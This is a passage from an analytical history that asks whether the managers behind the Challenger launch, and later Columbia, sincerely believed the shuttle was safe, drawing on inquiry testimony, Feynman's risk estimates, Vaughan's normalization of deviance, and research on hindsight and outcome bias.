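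NASA headquarters had heard much more, at the briefing of 19 August 1985. The commission judged that the erosion history presented there was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, which seems at odds with its finding that the decision-makers were unaware. Moore had not attended. His deputy for technical matters, Michael Weeks, chaired the meeting and at first told the House committee that he had shown Moore the briefing documents. Moore said he had first seen them a day or two after the accident. Weeks then withdrew his account. He also said he had not told Moore that Thiokol wanted to speed up the repair, but had reported that the erosion was not "an issue that ought to ground the fleet". The retraction is fairly good evidence, because in making it Weeks gave up the defence that his boss had seen everything.

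The briefing's charts also left out Thiokol's test results on cold rubber. McDonald, who was there for Thiokol, conceded to the commission that the audience might not have understood that temperature was a concern. Weeks said he saw the test results only after the accident.

Nobody at the briefing, from NASA or Thiokol, recommended grounding the shuttle. The House committee concluded that NASA's top technical staff "did not fully accept or understand" how serious the problem was. The committee did not say whether they had failed to understand the danger, which would be an honest mistake, or refused to accept it, which would be closer to self-deception.

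### The silence on the last night

Marshall's managers could have taken the argument about cold to Aldrich on the night before the launch. Lovingood had advised Reinartz to warn Aldrich that a delay was possible and to bring Lucas into the later call. Reinartz did neither. When a commissioner asked whether he had decided not to take the matter higher, he answered, "That is correct, sir."

General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy replied that he had told Lucas, but as director of Marshall, Lucas was not among the people who decided whether to launch.

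The commission was troubled by what it called a "propensity" at Marshall to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. The day after the report came out, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Managers Broke Oldest Rule in the Book* that evidence of safety problems had been played down "or sometimes withheld", wording that suggests intent more strongly than the commission's. The House committee said that Marshall's managers had shown poor judgement and that Reinartz might have broken NASA's policy on readiness reviews. But it found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed information "that they themselves deemed to be significant".

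That is a weak test of concealment, because a manager who had convinced himself that a warning was trivial could keep it from everyone above him and still pass.

### Whether knowing would have stopped the launch

The commission found it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Its evidence was mostly what they said afterwards. Thomas testified that if he had had the engineers' figure, nobody would have launched below 53 °F. Lucas said he would have objected, and Hardy had testified much the same. But after seven deaths, an official was unlikely to tell a televised inquiry that he would have launched anyway.

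The House committee looked instead at what Aldrich did on the morning of the launch, before he knew the outcome. Rockwell, the orbiter contractor, was worried about ice on the launch pad and refused to give an unqualified approval. Aldrich took the advice of NASA's own orbiter manager and engineering directors and went ahead. The committee reasoned that he would likewise have trusted the booster managers at Marshall and Thiokol about the O-rings, since they had a signed recommendation to launch. It therefore found no evidence that telling him about the O-ring concerns would have changed his decision.

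This is better evidence than the testimony, though the comparison is imperfect. Aldrich heard Rockwell's concern and asked others about it, while the objection from Thiokol's engineers never reached him. That objection was also supported by a history of damage on earlier flights. Contrary to the predictions of NASA's analysts, the ice did hit the shuttle, although it did not cause the accident.

The committee was also harder on Thiokol's engineers than the commission had been. NASA had called off the launch of flight 61-C, the one before Challenger's last, four times for reasons other than cold. It was below 53 °F on several of those occasions and in the low 40s on the first. Neither McDonald nor the flight's commander could recall anyone raising the cold as a problem. McDonald agreed that it had also been below 53 °F during some earlier attempts to launch Challenger's last flight, and that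 nobody had discussed temperature then either. When Congressman Ron Packard asked why not, he said he couldn't answer. Boisjoly, whose memos of the previous year had not asked for a temperature limit, explained that nobody had expected such severe cold before Thiokol could fix the joint. The committee concluded that the engineers' arguments may have sounded weaker on the night than they did once everyone knew the outcome. This is a fair point in the managers' favour, since they had heard Thiokol approve launch after launch without mentioning temperature. But it does not explain why they questioned the warning so much harder than its withdrawal.

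### The customer and the contract

The commission's last finding was that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan later disputed this picture of the managers. The commission relied heavily on testimony, which was mixed. Boisjoly had felt from the tone of the call that his managers were under a lot of pressure, and Lund said that Marshall's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, but Mason played down its effect on himself.

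The House committee reported that Thiokol stood to earn an incentive fee of probably about $75 million under its contract if it kept costs down. NASA could penalize the company for late deliveries or if a booster caused an accident. The contract therefore gave Thiokol's executives a reason to please NASA, but also a strong reason not to launch a booster they expected to fail.

So the four men probably did not expect it to fail. But an executive who wanted to keep a customer happy could have become sincerely confident by giving too much weight to the tests that favoured launching, and the commission's finding is compatible with that. The commission did not say whether the four men believed the recommendation when Kilminster sent it.

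### One in 100,000

Feynman asked about the shuttle as a whole. He pointed out that if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Some data supported the higher estimates. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that with special care NASA might get below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

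Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines would fail on a mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman guessed that undiscovered problems alone would bring the risk to about 1 in 500. Engineers at the company that made the engines were far more optimistic than those at Marshall, but the managers were more optimistic than any of the engineers, including those at Marshall who reported to them.

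Feynman gave no calculation behind the 1 in 100,000 figure, and NASA's usual methods could not have produced one. To find dangerous parts, its engineers used failure modes and effects analysis, in which they assumed that each component had failed and traced the worst that could follow. After the accident, the resulting list of critical items had 748 parts with no backup and 1,621 with one backup. The engineers did not estimate how likely any of the failures were. The House committee thought the method was a good way to find critical parts, but could not see how NASA would know which ones to worry about most without probabilities.

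NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the committee that the agency had tried only once to assess the probability of losing a shuttle, at the request of the Department of Energy, which was studying the danger of launching a plutonium power source. Feynman quoted a February 1985 NASA document that supplied shuttle data for a safety analysis of this kind. It stated that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", and that crewed programmes had come to rely on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probability.

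Feynman could not tell whether the managers meant that the probability of success was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Their figure probably began as a description of how safe a crewed spacecraft had to be, which people came to treat as a measurement. The figures support this, because the same 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster for the engines alone and for the whole shuttle would mean that the boosters, fuel tank and orbiter added no risk.

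NASA officials gave the House committee two reasons for distrusting probabilities. They said that statistical methods could not guarantee enough margin to protect a crew, and that engineers redesigned a part once they had found a way for it to fail, so the old data no longer applied. The committee accepted that data were scarce, but noted that this limited engineering judgement just as much. It also found that NASA applied the argument selectively. When the agency certified the main engines, it counted their total running time even though it had replaced major parts along the way. Feynman similarly objected that NASA refused to estimate the shuttle's reliability from the history of rocket failures, but cited the history of crewed flight as evidence that the shuttle was reliable.

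The shuttle's record of successful flights was also weak evidence that the risk was low. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA still had a 79 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights without losing a shuttle. Feynman argued that the near failures were more informative, because there should have been almost none if the risk was only 1 in 100,000, and NASA had already had many.

### Funding or sincere belief

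Feynman thought that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he left open whether they were after funding or sincerely believed the figure. The document he quoted was written for a safety analysis that other officials would read, so whoever wrote it had some reason to be reassuring. But anyone who privately accepted a risk of 1 in 100 would have found it hard to send a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, into space aboard Challenger.

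If the managers were sincere, Feynman wrote, there must have been "an almost incredible lack of communication" between them and their engineers. The commission found a good deal of evidence of this. According to the Los Angeles Times, NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had only two people who each spent less than a quarter of their time on safety and quality. Marshall's quality staff reported to the official who developed the hardware they were checking. Marshall sent Houston a single copy of its monthly list of open problems, and it went to an engineer in an unrelated division.

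Poor communication cannot explain everything, however, because Mulloy had the erosion data and still trusted the limits. Feynman thought officials had "fooled themselves". Their erosion formula assumed that the depth of the damage rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, and the engineers had chosen that exponent because it best fitted data on a similar material. Feynman objected less to the formula than to "believing the answer".

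He found the same habit among the people who certified the main engines. NASA originally let an engine fly for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump after 1,375 seconds at full power or its equivalent, and NASA made that the new limit. Officials defended this by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. They also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

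In the shuttle's software work, by contrast, Feynman saw no sign of people gradually fooling themselves. An independent group tested every new program as if it were a customer, trying to find fault with it. Programmers treated any error found at that stage as very serious and studied how it had happened. There had been only about six such errors. However, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

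Mulloy eventually described his own reasoning in much the same way. In June 1986 he told the House committee that NASA had recognized the flaw in the joint, not fixed it, kept flying, and in the end "convinced ourselves that it was an acceptable risk". The committee called this "a type of collective rationalization" and offered it as a possible explanation alongside bad technical judgement. Mulloy's testimony is the most direct statement any of the managers made about how he came to believe that the joint was safe. However, he gave it after months of questioning, and it reflects better on him than concealment would. In May he had still been defending the 0.090-inch limit, so he may not have seen his reasoning this way until after the commission had criticized it.

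## 1988–2003: The case that Challenger's managers were sincere

Mulloy told Congress that NASA had convinced itself the joint was an acceptable risk, but he did not explain how trained engineers could do that. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, who studied how executives think, offered an explanation in 1988, and Diane Vaughan offered a much longer one in 1996. All three thought the managers' confidence was real. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after accepting a different fault for years in much the same way.

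### Trimming the margin

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, blamed a process they called fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly inconsistent goals, and both try to learn from experience. After several successes a safety margin can look like waste, so someone trims it, perhaps by dropping a test or an inspection. Nothing breaks, which seems to show that the margin was too generous, so someone trims it again. Each cut lowers the chance of success, and the cuts continue until a serious failure occurs.

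NASA reduced its safety staff while it was flying more often. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures*, written after the Columbia accident, quotes the Presidential Commission's explanation that NASA had expected "routine" flights to need less safety and quality work.

Starbuck and Milliken also compared theories of how a success affects the odds of the next one. In one theory, the odds are the same on every flight, whatever happened before. In another, people learn by doing, so a success makes the next one more likely because the staff have gained practice and the design has proved itself. In a third, success makes people relax and cut back, which makes the next success less likely, while a failure can improve the odds by frightening them. NASA's managers reasoned as if they were learning, but the theory of fine-tuning implies that they were also relaxing.

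A hypothetical calculation shows why people inside an organization would struggle to tell the difference. Suppose the first flight has a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, and after each success managers cut safety margins enough to raise the risk by a fifth. They would have about a two in three chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Their record would look better after each flight, but the risk on the 25th would be about 8 per cent.

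### What 24 safe flights were worth

NASA declared the shuttle operational after its fourth flight, and the next 20 seemed to prove it right. But 24 safe flights in a row had a 79 per cent chance of happening (0.99²⁴) at the engineers' estimated failure risk of 1 in 100 per flight, and a 99.98 per cent chance at the managers' 1 in 100,000. The safe run was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

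A manager who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up about 56 per cent confident in his own. The flight record would have favoured his figure by 20 to 1 only after about 300 safe flights in a row, which would have taken 33 years at the 1985 rate of nine flights a year.

The record also could not rule out a very dangerous shuttle. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 24 successes are consistent with a risk p as high as nearly 12 per cent, or one loss in every eight or nine flights, found by solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05. After Challenger's loss, the evidence strongly favoured a risk of 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000, because 24 successes followed by a failure are nearly 800 times likelier at the higher risk.

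This arithmetic partly excuses the managers' confidence, but not the figure of 1 in 100,000. A spotless record was likely either way, and they could sincerely find it reassuring, but supporting that figure would have taken far more flights.

Counting only successes and failures also leaves out near misses, which could have become accidents but did not. When gas burned past a primary O-ring in 1985 and the secondary ring stopped it, an engineer could conclude that the backup had worked or that the shuttle had nearly been lost. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested which conclusion people tend to draw. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to assess a fictional manager who had made questionable decisions on an uncrewed spacecraft project. The mission succeeded in one version, survived by luck in another and failed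 in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the failed manager much lower, although all three had made the same decisions.

In another experiment, people operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when bad weather was possible. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everybody had the same information about the odds. Driving a simulated rover is very different from deciding whether to launch a shuttle, but these people had no contract or launch schedule to protect. If they still found earlier luck reassuring, the shuttle managers could have done so without any dishonest motive. The pressure to launch would have made that conclusion even more attractive.

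### What managers noticed

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) wrote a chapter on how executives perceive their surroundings, including how facts reach them. People rely on what Starbuck and Milliken called perceptual filters, which amplify some information and weaken the rest. Without these filters, a concertgoer would hear every cough and squeaking chair as clearly as the music. But filters can also remove important information without the person knowing.

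Starbuck and Milliken divided perception into noticing (sorting signals from noise) and sensemaking (fitting a signal into a framework that gives it meaning). They admitted that people usually do both at once, but the distinction is useful for Challenger because different managers went wrong at different stages.

On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the ice on the pad found very low temperatures on the boosters. Booster temperatures were not part of the crew's assignment, so they did not report them, and nobody higher up received the readings. According to Starbuck and Milliken, organizations often lose information this way because they discourage people from reporting what lies outside their job and because superiors tend to ignore what their subordinates do report.

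Mulloy had a different problem, since he had followed the erosion closely enough to put a launch constraint on it. The people closest to the joint had noticed nearly all the damage. They had measured and photographed it, and they considered it acceptable within limits. This fits poorly with Starbuck and Milliken's suspicion that noticing matters at least as much as sensemaking. Aldrich is a better example of a failure to notice, since the erosion was already classed as unimportant in the papers that reached him.

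Success can also distort the framework. Starbuck and Milliken argued that people who succeed repeatedly begin to credit their own skill rather than luck. NASA's staff had overcome so many technical difficulties that they came to expect to overcome the next one. They began to call the shuttle "operational", which in practice meant safe enough to carry passengers such as senators and schoolteachers. Public commitment may reinforce the effect. Starbuck and Milliken cited Ross and Staw's study of a large government project, which found that when people declared support for the project, they also erased information that had cast doubt on it. If the same thing happened at NASA, repeatedly signing certificates may have made the signatories more confident than their data justified.

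An honest search for bad news can still be badly designed. Top managers at Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, wanted to know whether electronic calculators threatened the company, so they had salesmen ask its customers. Almost all of them preferred mechanical calculators, and the salesmen kept reporting this while the number of customers plummeted. The engineers and managers who looked for a temperature effect only among damaged flights made a similar mistake, and they could have made it without meaning to.

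Starbuck and Milliken wanted investigators to study people's perceptual filters without accusing anyone, rather than look for errors, because many perceptions become errors only in retrospect. They pointed out that people at NASA had bent the same rules and ignored the same channels before earlier flights, and that nobody involved had called it a mistake when the shuttle came back. Their warning is reasonable, but their approach does not distinguish a manager who never thought to look for a problem from one who was afraid to look, since both have a filter. Managers also bear some responsibility for what they fail to notice, because they decide what their subordinates monitor.

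### Vaughan's search for misconduct

Vaughan had expected to find wrongdoing. She had already written a book on corporate crime and was considering a conference paper on secrecy in organizations when Challenger broke up. The hearings seemed to offer a typical case of managers breaking safety rules to keep to a launch schedule. Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, describes how Vaughan spent a year at Oxford reading about 5,000 pages of testimony and realized halfway through that she had "made a tremendous mistake".

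Vaughan defined misconduct as breaking a rule, so she checked the three most controversial violations that the commission had identified against NASA's procedures. She concluded that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. For example, commissioners had thought a "waiver" meant that managers had brushed a requirement aside, but at NASA it was a formal procedure. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls reading an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager who had pushed to launch, and realizing that the commission had not understood the manager's language and therefore how NASA made the decision.

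The book took her about nine years. She worked through 122,000 pages of NASA material and 160 interviews that investigators had conducted for the commission. She read the documents before doing her own interviews because she expected hindsight to colour what people remembered. Boisjoly and Marshall's Leon Ray, the two men who had fought hardest over the joint, taught her how it worked. Her book cleared their opponents of misconduct, a conclusion they did not necessarily agree with.

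Vaughan found a five-step cycle, which she called the normalization of deviance. On flight 41-B, for example, the signal of danger was two eroded rings. Thiokol officially acknowledged the danger in a problem report. Engineers reviewed the evidence and arrived at the 0.090-inch limit. Officials then formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched the next shuttle.

Each review started from the result of the last one. By 1985 engineers were comparing new damage with what earlier reviews had accepted, rather than with the original design, which allowed none. No single step looked reckless, because nobody ever had to approve the full departure from that design. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

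The same cycle can also produce justified confidence. Vaughan told Davies that no test could simulate all the forces on a shuttle in flight, so engineers expected anomalies and learned by flying. An engineer who treated every departure from prediction as a reason to stop would never fly anything new. To tell useful learning from drift, someone has to compare the result with the original specification at each review, which Marshall's routine did not require.

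Vaughan thought the pattern of damage made the drift harder to see. After a flight with an eroded ring, the next often had little or no damage, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some cases, like the blackened grease after the record cold of January 1985, seemed too unusual to happen again. Once erosion was frequent, it looked normal.

### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan gave two further reasons why the cycle continued. She called the first the culture of production. The White House and Congress had underfunded NASA's ambitious goals, and by the 1980s its staff accepted deadlines, efficiency and deference to rank as part of good engineering. She thought a manager in this culture could trade some safety for cost or schedule without seeing it as deviant. The second was structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure hides a danger even if nobody is trying to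 hide it. Senior officials and safety staff relied on the project's own analysis, so they received its conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

The best evidence of sincerity in Vaughan's account is how NASA treated other faults. According to her chapter in *NASA Cultures*, it always halted flights to correct a problem that clearly threatened to destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct leading to the main engine. Managers willing to risk astronauts' lives to protect the schedule would have had the same reason to fly with a cracked duct. They apparently saw the O-rings as a different kind of problem. The Presidential Commission had written that they accepted growing risk "because they got away with it the last time", but Vaughan insisted that nobody had been playing Russian roulette. In her view, engineering analysis as well as past success had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

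But a cracked duct is hard to misinterpret, while eroded rings could be interpreted in several ways. Motivated reasoning is easiest when the evidence is ambiguous, and Vaughan herself says that the schedule did not allow thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Her example is therefore strong evidence against a cynical gamble but weaker evidence against self-deception.

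Her test for misconduct also misses cases in which managers followed NASA's rules but left out something the listener needed, as when Marshall's one-page summary of the January 1985 flight did not mention temperature. Some of the apparent violations are still open to dispute, such as Reinartz's silence towards Aldrich and Mulloy's six waivers.

Vaughan would say that structural secrecy explains much of the minimizing the Presidential Commission described, because detail tends to disappear as a report moves up a hierarchy. The commission quoted Thiokol's position that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". This supports her to some extent, because it admits the defect and claims that people had judged it tolerable, which is what the fourth step of her cycle produces. But the documents would look much the same if a few people had deliberately dropped the awkward details, and her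 theory can't be used to distinguish the two explanations without evidence about each summary and its author.

Vaughan also wrote that engineers and managers "together" had developed the view that let them carry on. That fits 1984 better than the last months before the accident. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) discusses an insider's account of Thiokol in those months, and its author was most surprised by how rigorous and well supported the engineers' concern about the seals was. Vaughan did not ignore the memos, but by late 1985 Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors, so not everyone on the team still believed the joint was safe. The managers may still have been sincere, but they could no longer claim that everyone who knew the joint agreed with them.

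### McDonald's charge

Allan McDonald was less forgiving. According to Aerossurance, he wrote in *Truth, Lies and 'O' Rings* that some people at both NASA and Thiokol were untruthful in the days and months after the disaster. McDonald was well placed to know, and he brought the teleconference to the commission's attention. But he was also a party to the dispute and had lost the argument that night.

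Even if he was right about the cover-up, that would not show that the managers had expected the booster to fail, since managers whose honest mistake had killed seven people would also have reason to lie about it. A cover-up would do more to weaken their testimony, because anyone who misled investigators about what happened might also have misled them about what he had believed.

Vaughan avoids some of this by preferring documents written before the accident. But an official document records only the reasons that someone was willing to put in writing and send to others. Thiokol's flight reviews contain arguments for accepting erosion, while Boisjoly's warning went into a private company memo. Historians can find both, but managers with private doubts had little reason to write them down, and unrecorded doubts cannot be recovered.

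### Whether culture is an excuse

Malcolm Gladwell brought Vaughan's argument to a wide public in a *New Yorker* article on the disaster in January 1996. *Managed risk* (1996) summarizes his message as "no one thing was at fault", with the blame falling on the nature of complex systems and the culture of large organizations. Readers could easily conclude from this that no person was at fault.

Vaughan wrote that individual negligence, complacency or carelessness did not explain why NASA kept flying. She did hold some people responsible, particularly the leaders in the White House and Congress who gave NASA goals without the money to meet them. But budget decisions made years earlier cannot explain why Mason did not poll the engineers in the same building. Vaughan argues that the participants fell back on the formal procedure for readiness reviews, which gave engineers a secondary role. That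 explains why excluding the engineers felt normal to the participants, but Mason could still have polled them.

The cultural account makes a more convincing case that the managers were sincere than that they were blameless, because explaining why someone held a belief doesn't settle whether they should have held it. If every inspector in an office has stopped ordering scans of cracked beams, that habit helps explain why one of them certified a bridge that fell. But she still saw the crack and could have ordered the scan.

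If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers without changing the budget, schedule and safety organization would not solve the problem, because their successors would probably come to believe the same things.

### Columbia

NASA had replaced most of them by January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Sixteen days later the damaged wing failed as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. It was the shuttle program's 113th flight and second loss, a rate of about 1 in 56, which is much closer to the engineers' old estimate than to the managers'.

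The design specifications did not allow foam to come off the tank or hot gas to reach an O-ring. But engineers had expected launch and flight to damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, they classed the damage as a maintenance problem, a label it kept for more than 20 years. A few days after the accident, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, held up a piece of foam and dismissed it as the likely cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. He probably meant it, since he was publicly making a claim that investigators were about to check.

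Foam is in one respect a better example of sincere belief than the O-rings. Worried engineers wrote a series of memos about O-ring erosion before Challenger. *NASA Cultures* reports no such memos about foam, and nobody had to overrule an engineer like Roger Boisjoly to keep flying with it.

That changed after the foam hit the wing. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, and managers blocked the requests because they had not come through the proper channels. Taking the pictures would also have meant turning the orbiter, prolonging the mission and probably delaying an important later launch. As in 1986, managers wanted numbers and expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Boeing engineers had estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater without understanding its limitations. Brown, a historian of technology writing in the same volume, blames their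 lack of understanding on computers hiding the underlying calculations.

Vaughan thought the managers saw only the cost of the pictures because they already believed the mission was safe. That is plausible, but people who deceive themselves also turn down evidence that might show they are wrong. Which explanation is right depends on whether any of the managers suspected the images would contain bad news, and the blocked requests alone cannot settle that.

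The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the accident's organizational causes were "rooted in the Space Shuttle Program's history and culture". It found that NASA had repeated the pattern that led to Challenger. Vaughan had joined the board's staff and largely written the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the finding did not independently confirm her theory. The board's endorsement is still some evidence for it, and the facts of the recurrence do not depend on her. Different managers, dealing with a different part, had again come to treat a forbidden event as an expected one. This makes it hard to blame the first accident mainly on the character of Mulloy or his colleagues, though it could also mean that the same pressures tempt each new set of managers towards the same convenient belief.

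After Challenger, NASA began recording every anomaly so that it could follow trends, let working engineers take part in the whole readiness review and brought astronauts into management. But it only partly followed the commission's recommendation for an independent safety office with authority over all safety staff. It created the office at headquarters, but each NASA centre kept its own safety organization, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. The number of safety staff increased at first, then budget cuts reduced it again. Safety staff attended the management meeting on Columbia's damage, and none challenged the conclusion that the shuttle was safe.

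## From the 1990s: Hindsight research applied to accident inquiries

The Presidential Commission, the House committee and Vaughan all studied Challenger's managers knowing that the shuttle had broken apart. Psychologists had been measuring since the 1970s how much knowing an outcome distorts judgement, and in the 1990s legal scholars and safety researchers began applying their results to accidents. Hindsight makes obscure dangers look obvious, which can make a sincere manager look insincere. A manager who called a system safe despite an obvious danger was probably lying or deceiving himself, but he may simply have missed an obscure one.

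### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his own early papers, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Pearl Harbor attack as the source of his subject. Her book showed how people came to blame the Navy's commander for missing signals that were hidden among irrelevant information. Fischhoff wanted an experiment that could separate hindsight bias from what people really learn by knowing the outcome.

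Fischhoff published the results as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four other groups read the same passage with a last sentence stating one of these outcomes, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups read something false. Fischhoff told everyone to judge from the information in the passage.

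Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using two historical events and two psychotherapy cases. In every one, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won rated the fact that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as most relevant, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less.

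Trying to set the outcome aside hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average gap was still 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the estimates of students who had not known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. An investigator who asks what a manager should have foreseen has much the same task.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. This is a reason to be careful with witnesses who remember always knowing that the joint was dangerous. Hindsight bias cannot explain why Mulloy remembered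 being confident, because it would have made him remember more doubt, but self-interest could.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public register of replications, lists three attempts and counts two as failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues' attempt failed in 2025, and they concluded that Fischhoff's original experiment replicated poorly. Other researchers have also found the bias among surgeons reviewing operations and doctors reviewing diagnoses, but its size in any one setting is uncertain.

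After the Challenger accident, Feynman asked engineers to estimate the shuttle's risk, so hindsight may have raised their estimates. But in Fischhoff's experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it on average, and multiplied them by 3.5 at most. That is far too little to turn 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 100. The comparison is rough, because the effect was larger for less likely outcomes and Fischhoff tested none that his students had thought less than about 6 per cent likely.

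### Judging a decision by its result

People also judge a decision-maker more harshly after a bad result, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the doctor's thinking from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to +3, for clearly correct. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

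Across seven such pairs of cases, the decision that ended well scored 0.7 higher. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

In a later experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two packs of cards on their behalf. The classmate chose once from an ordinary pack and once from a pack of unknown mixture, and a red card won both of them $20. When both draws won, 18 of the 19 students who changed their minds about the classmate became more willing to let the classmate choose again. When both lost, 20 of the 25 who changed their minds became less willing. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people recruited online and again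 found that a good outcome improved the ratings.

Baron and Hershey thought that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. When a judge doesn't know what information the decision-maker had, a bad result is evidence about that information, and they gave shuttle accidents as an example where it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision at first. They added that outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. People whose safety claims are under inquiry often have that motive. Research on hindsight is therefore a weaker defense for a manager who may be hiding something than for one who has disclosed everything he knew.

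### Jurors and a flood

In American negligence law, a jury must judge a defendant by what he should have known before the accident. Under a widely used test, he should have taken a precaution if it cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) built an experiment around this test in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth.

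Hiring an operator to raise the bridge in winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. Ice or a loose boat might still block the water.

Twenty-five participants heard this as members of a planning committee, before any flood, and 24 per cent chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard it as jurors. In their version the city had not hired anyone, a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and a bakery was suing. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Even so, 57 per cent held the city liable for not hiring the operator.

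The judge also warned about half of the jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Of these jurors, 56 per cent found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Other research has likewise found that warning people about hindsight, urging them to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers does little to reduce the bias.

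The jurors were students who reached their verdicts alone, and Kamin and Rachlinski left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove his case. A trial also directs attention to blame more than a planning meeting does. Kamin and Rachlinski also raised the possibility that the planners were the ones who got it wrong, because people underestimate the likelihood of events that have not happened yet, which they called a "foresight bias". This would describe the shuttle managers rather well. The experiment cannot show which group was nearer the truth, because nobody knows how likely the imaginary flood was.

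A real court in Italy faced a similar question in 2012, when it sentenced a group of scientists and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter, for failing to warn the people of L'Aquila of an earthquake that killed about 300. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) suggested in *Looking Backward and Forward* that the court had overestimated the group's foresight. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists but upheld the conviction of the official, who had publicly reassured residents that there was no danger, and shortened his sentence. The judges excused the failure to foresee the earthquake more readily than the claim that people were safe.

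### What made sense at the time

Safety researchers applied these findings to accident reports. David Woods, who studied how people handle emergencies in control rooms and operating theatres, wrote with colleagues that reviewers who know the outcome tend to simplify the problem people faced, passing over uncertainties and trade-offs until the right choice seems "crystal clear". A commentary printed with Fischhoff's reprinted paper quotes the passage. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who worked with Woods, regarded hindsight bias as the main obstacle to investigating accidents. Sidney Dekker, who wrote guides for investigators, objected to reports that list what people failed to notice or do, because such lists describe the situation as the investigator knows it rather than as the people involved saw it.

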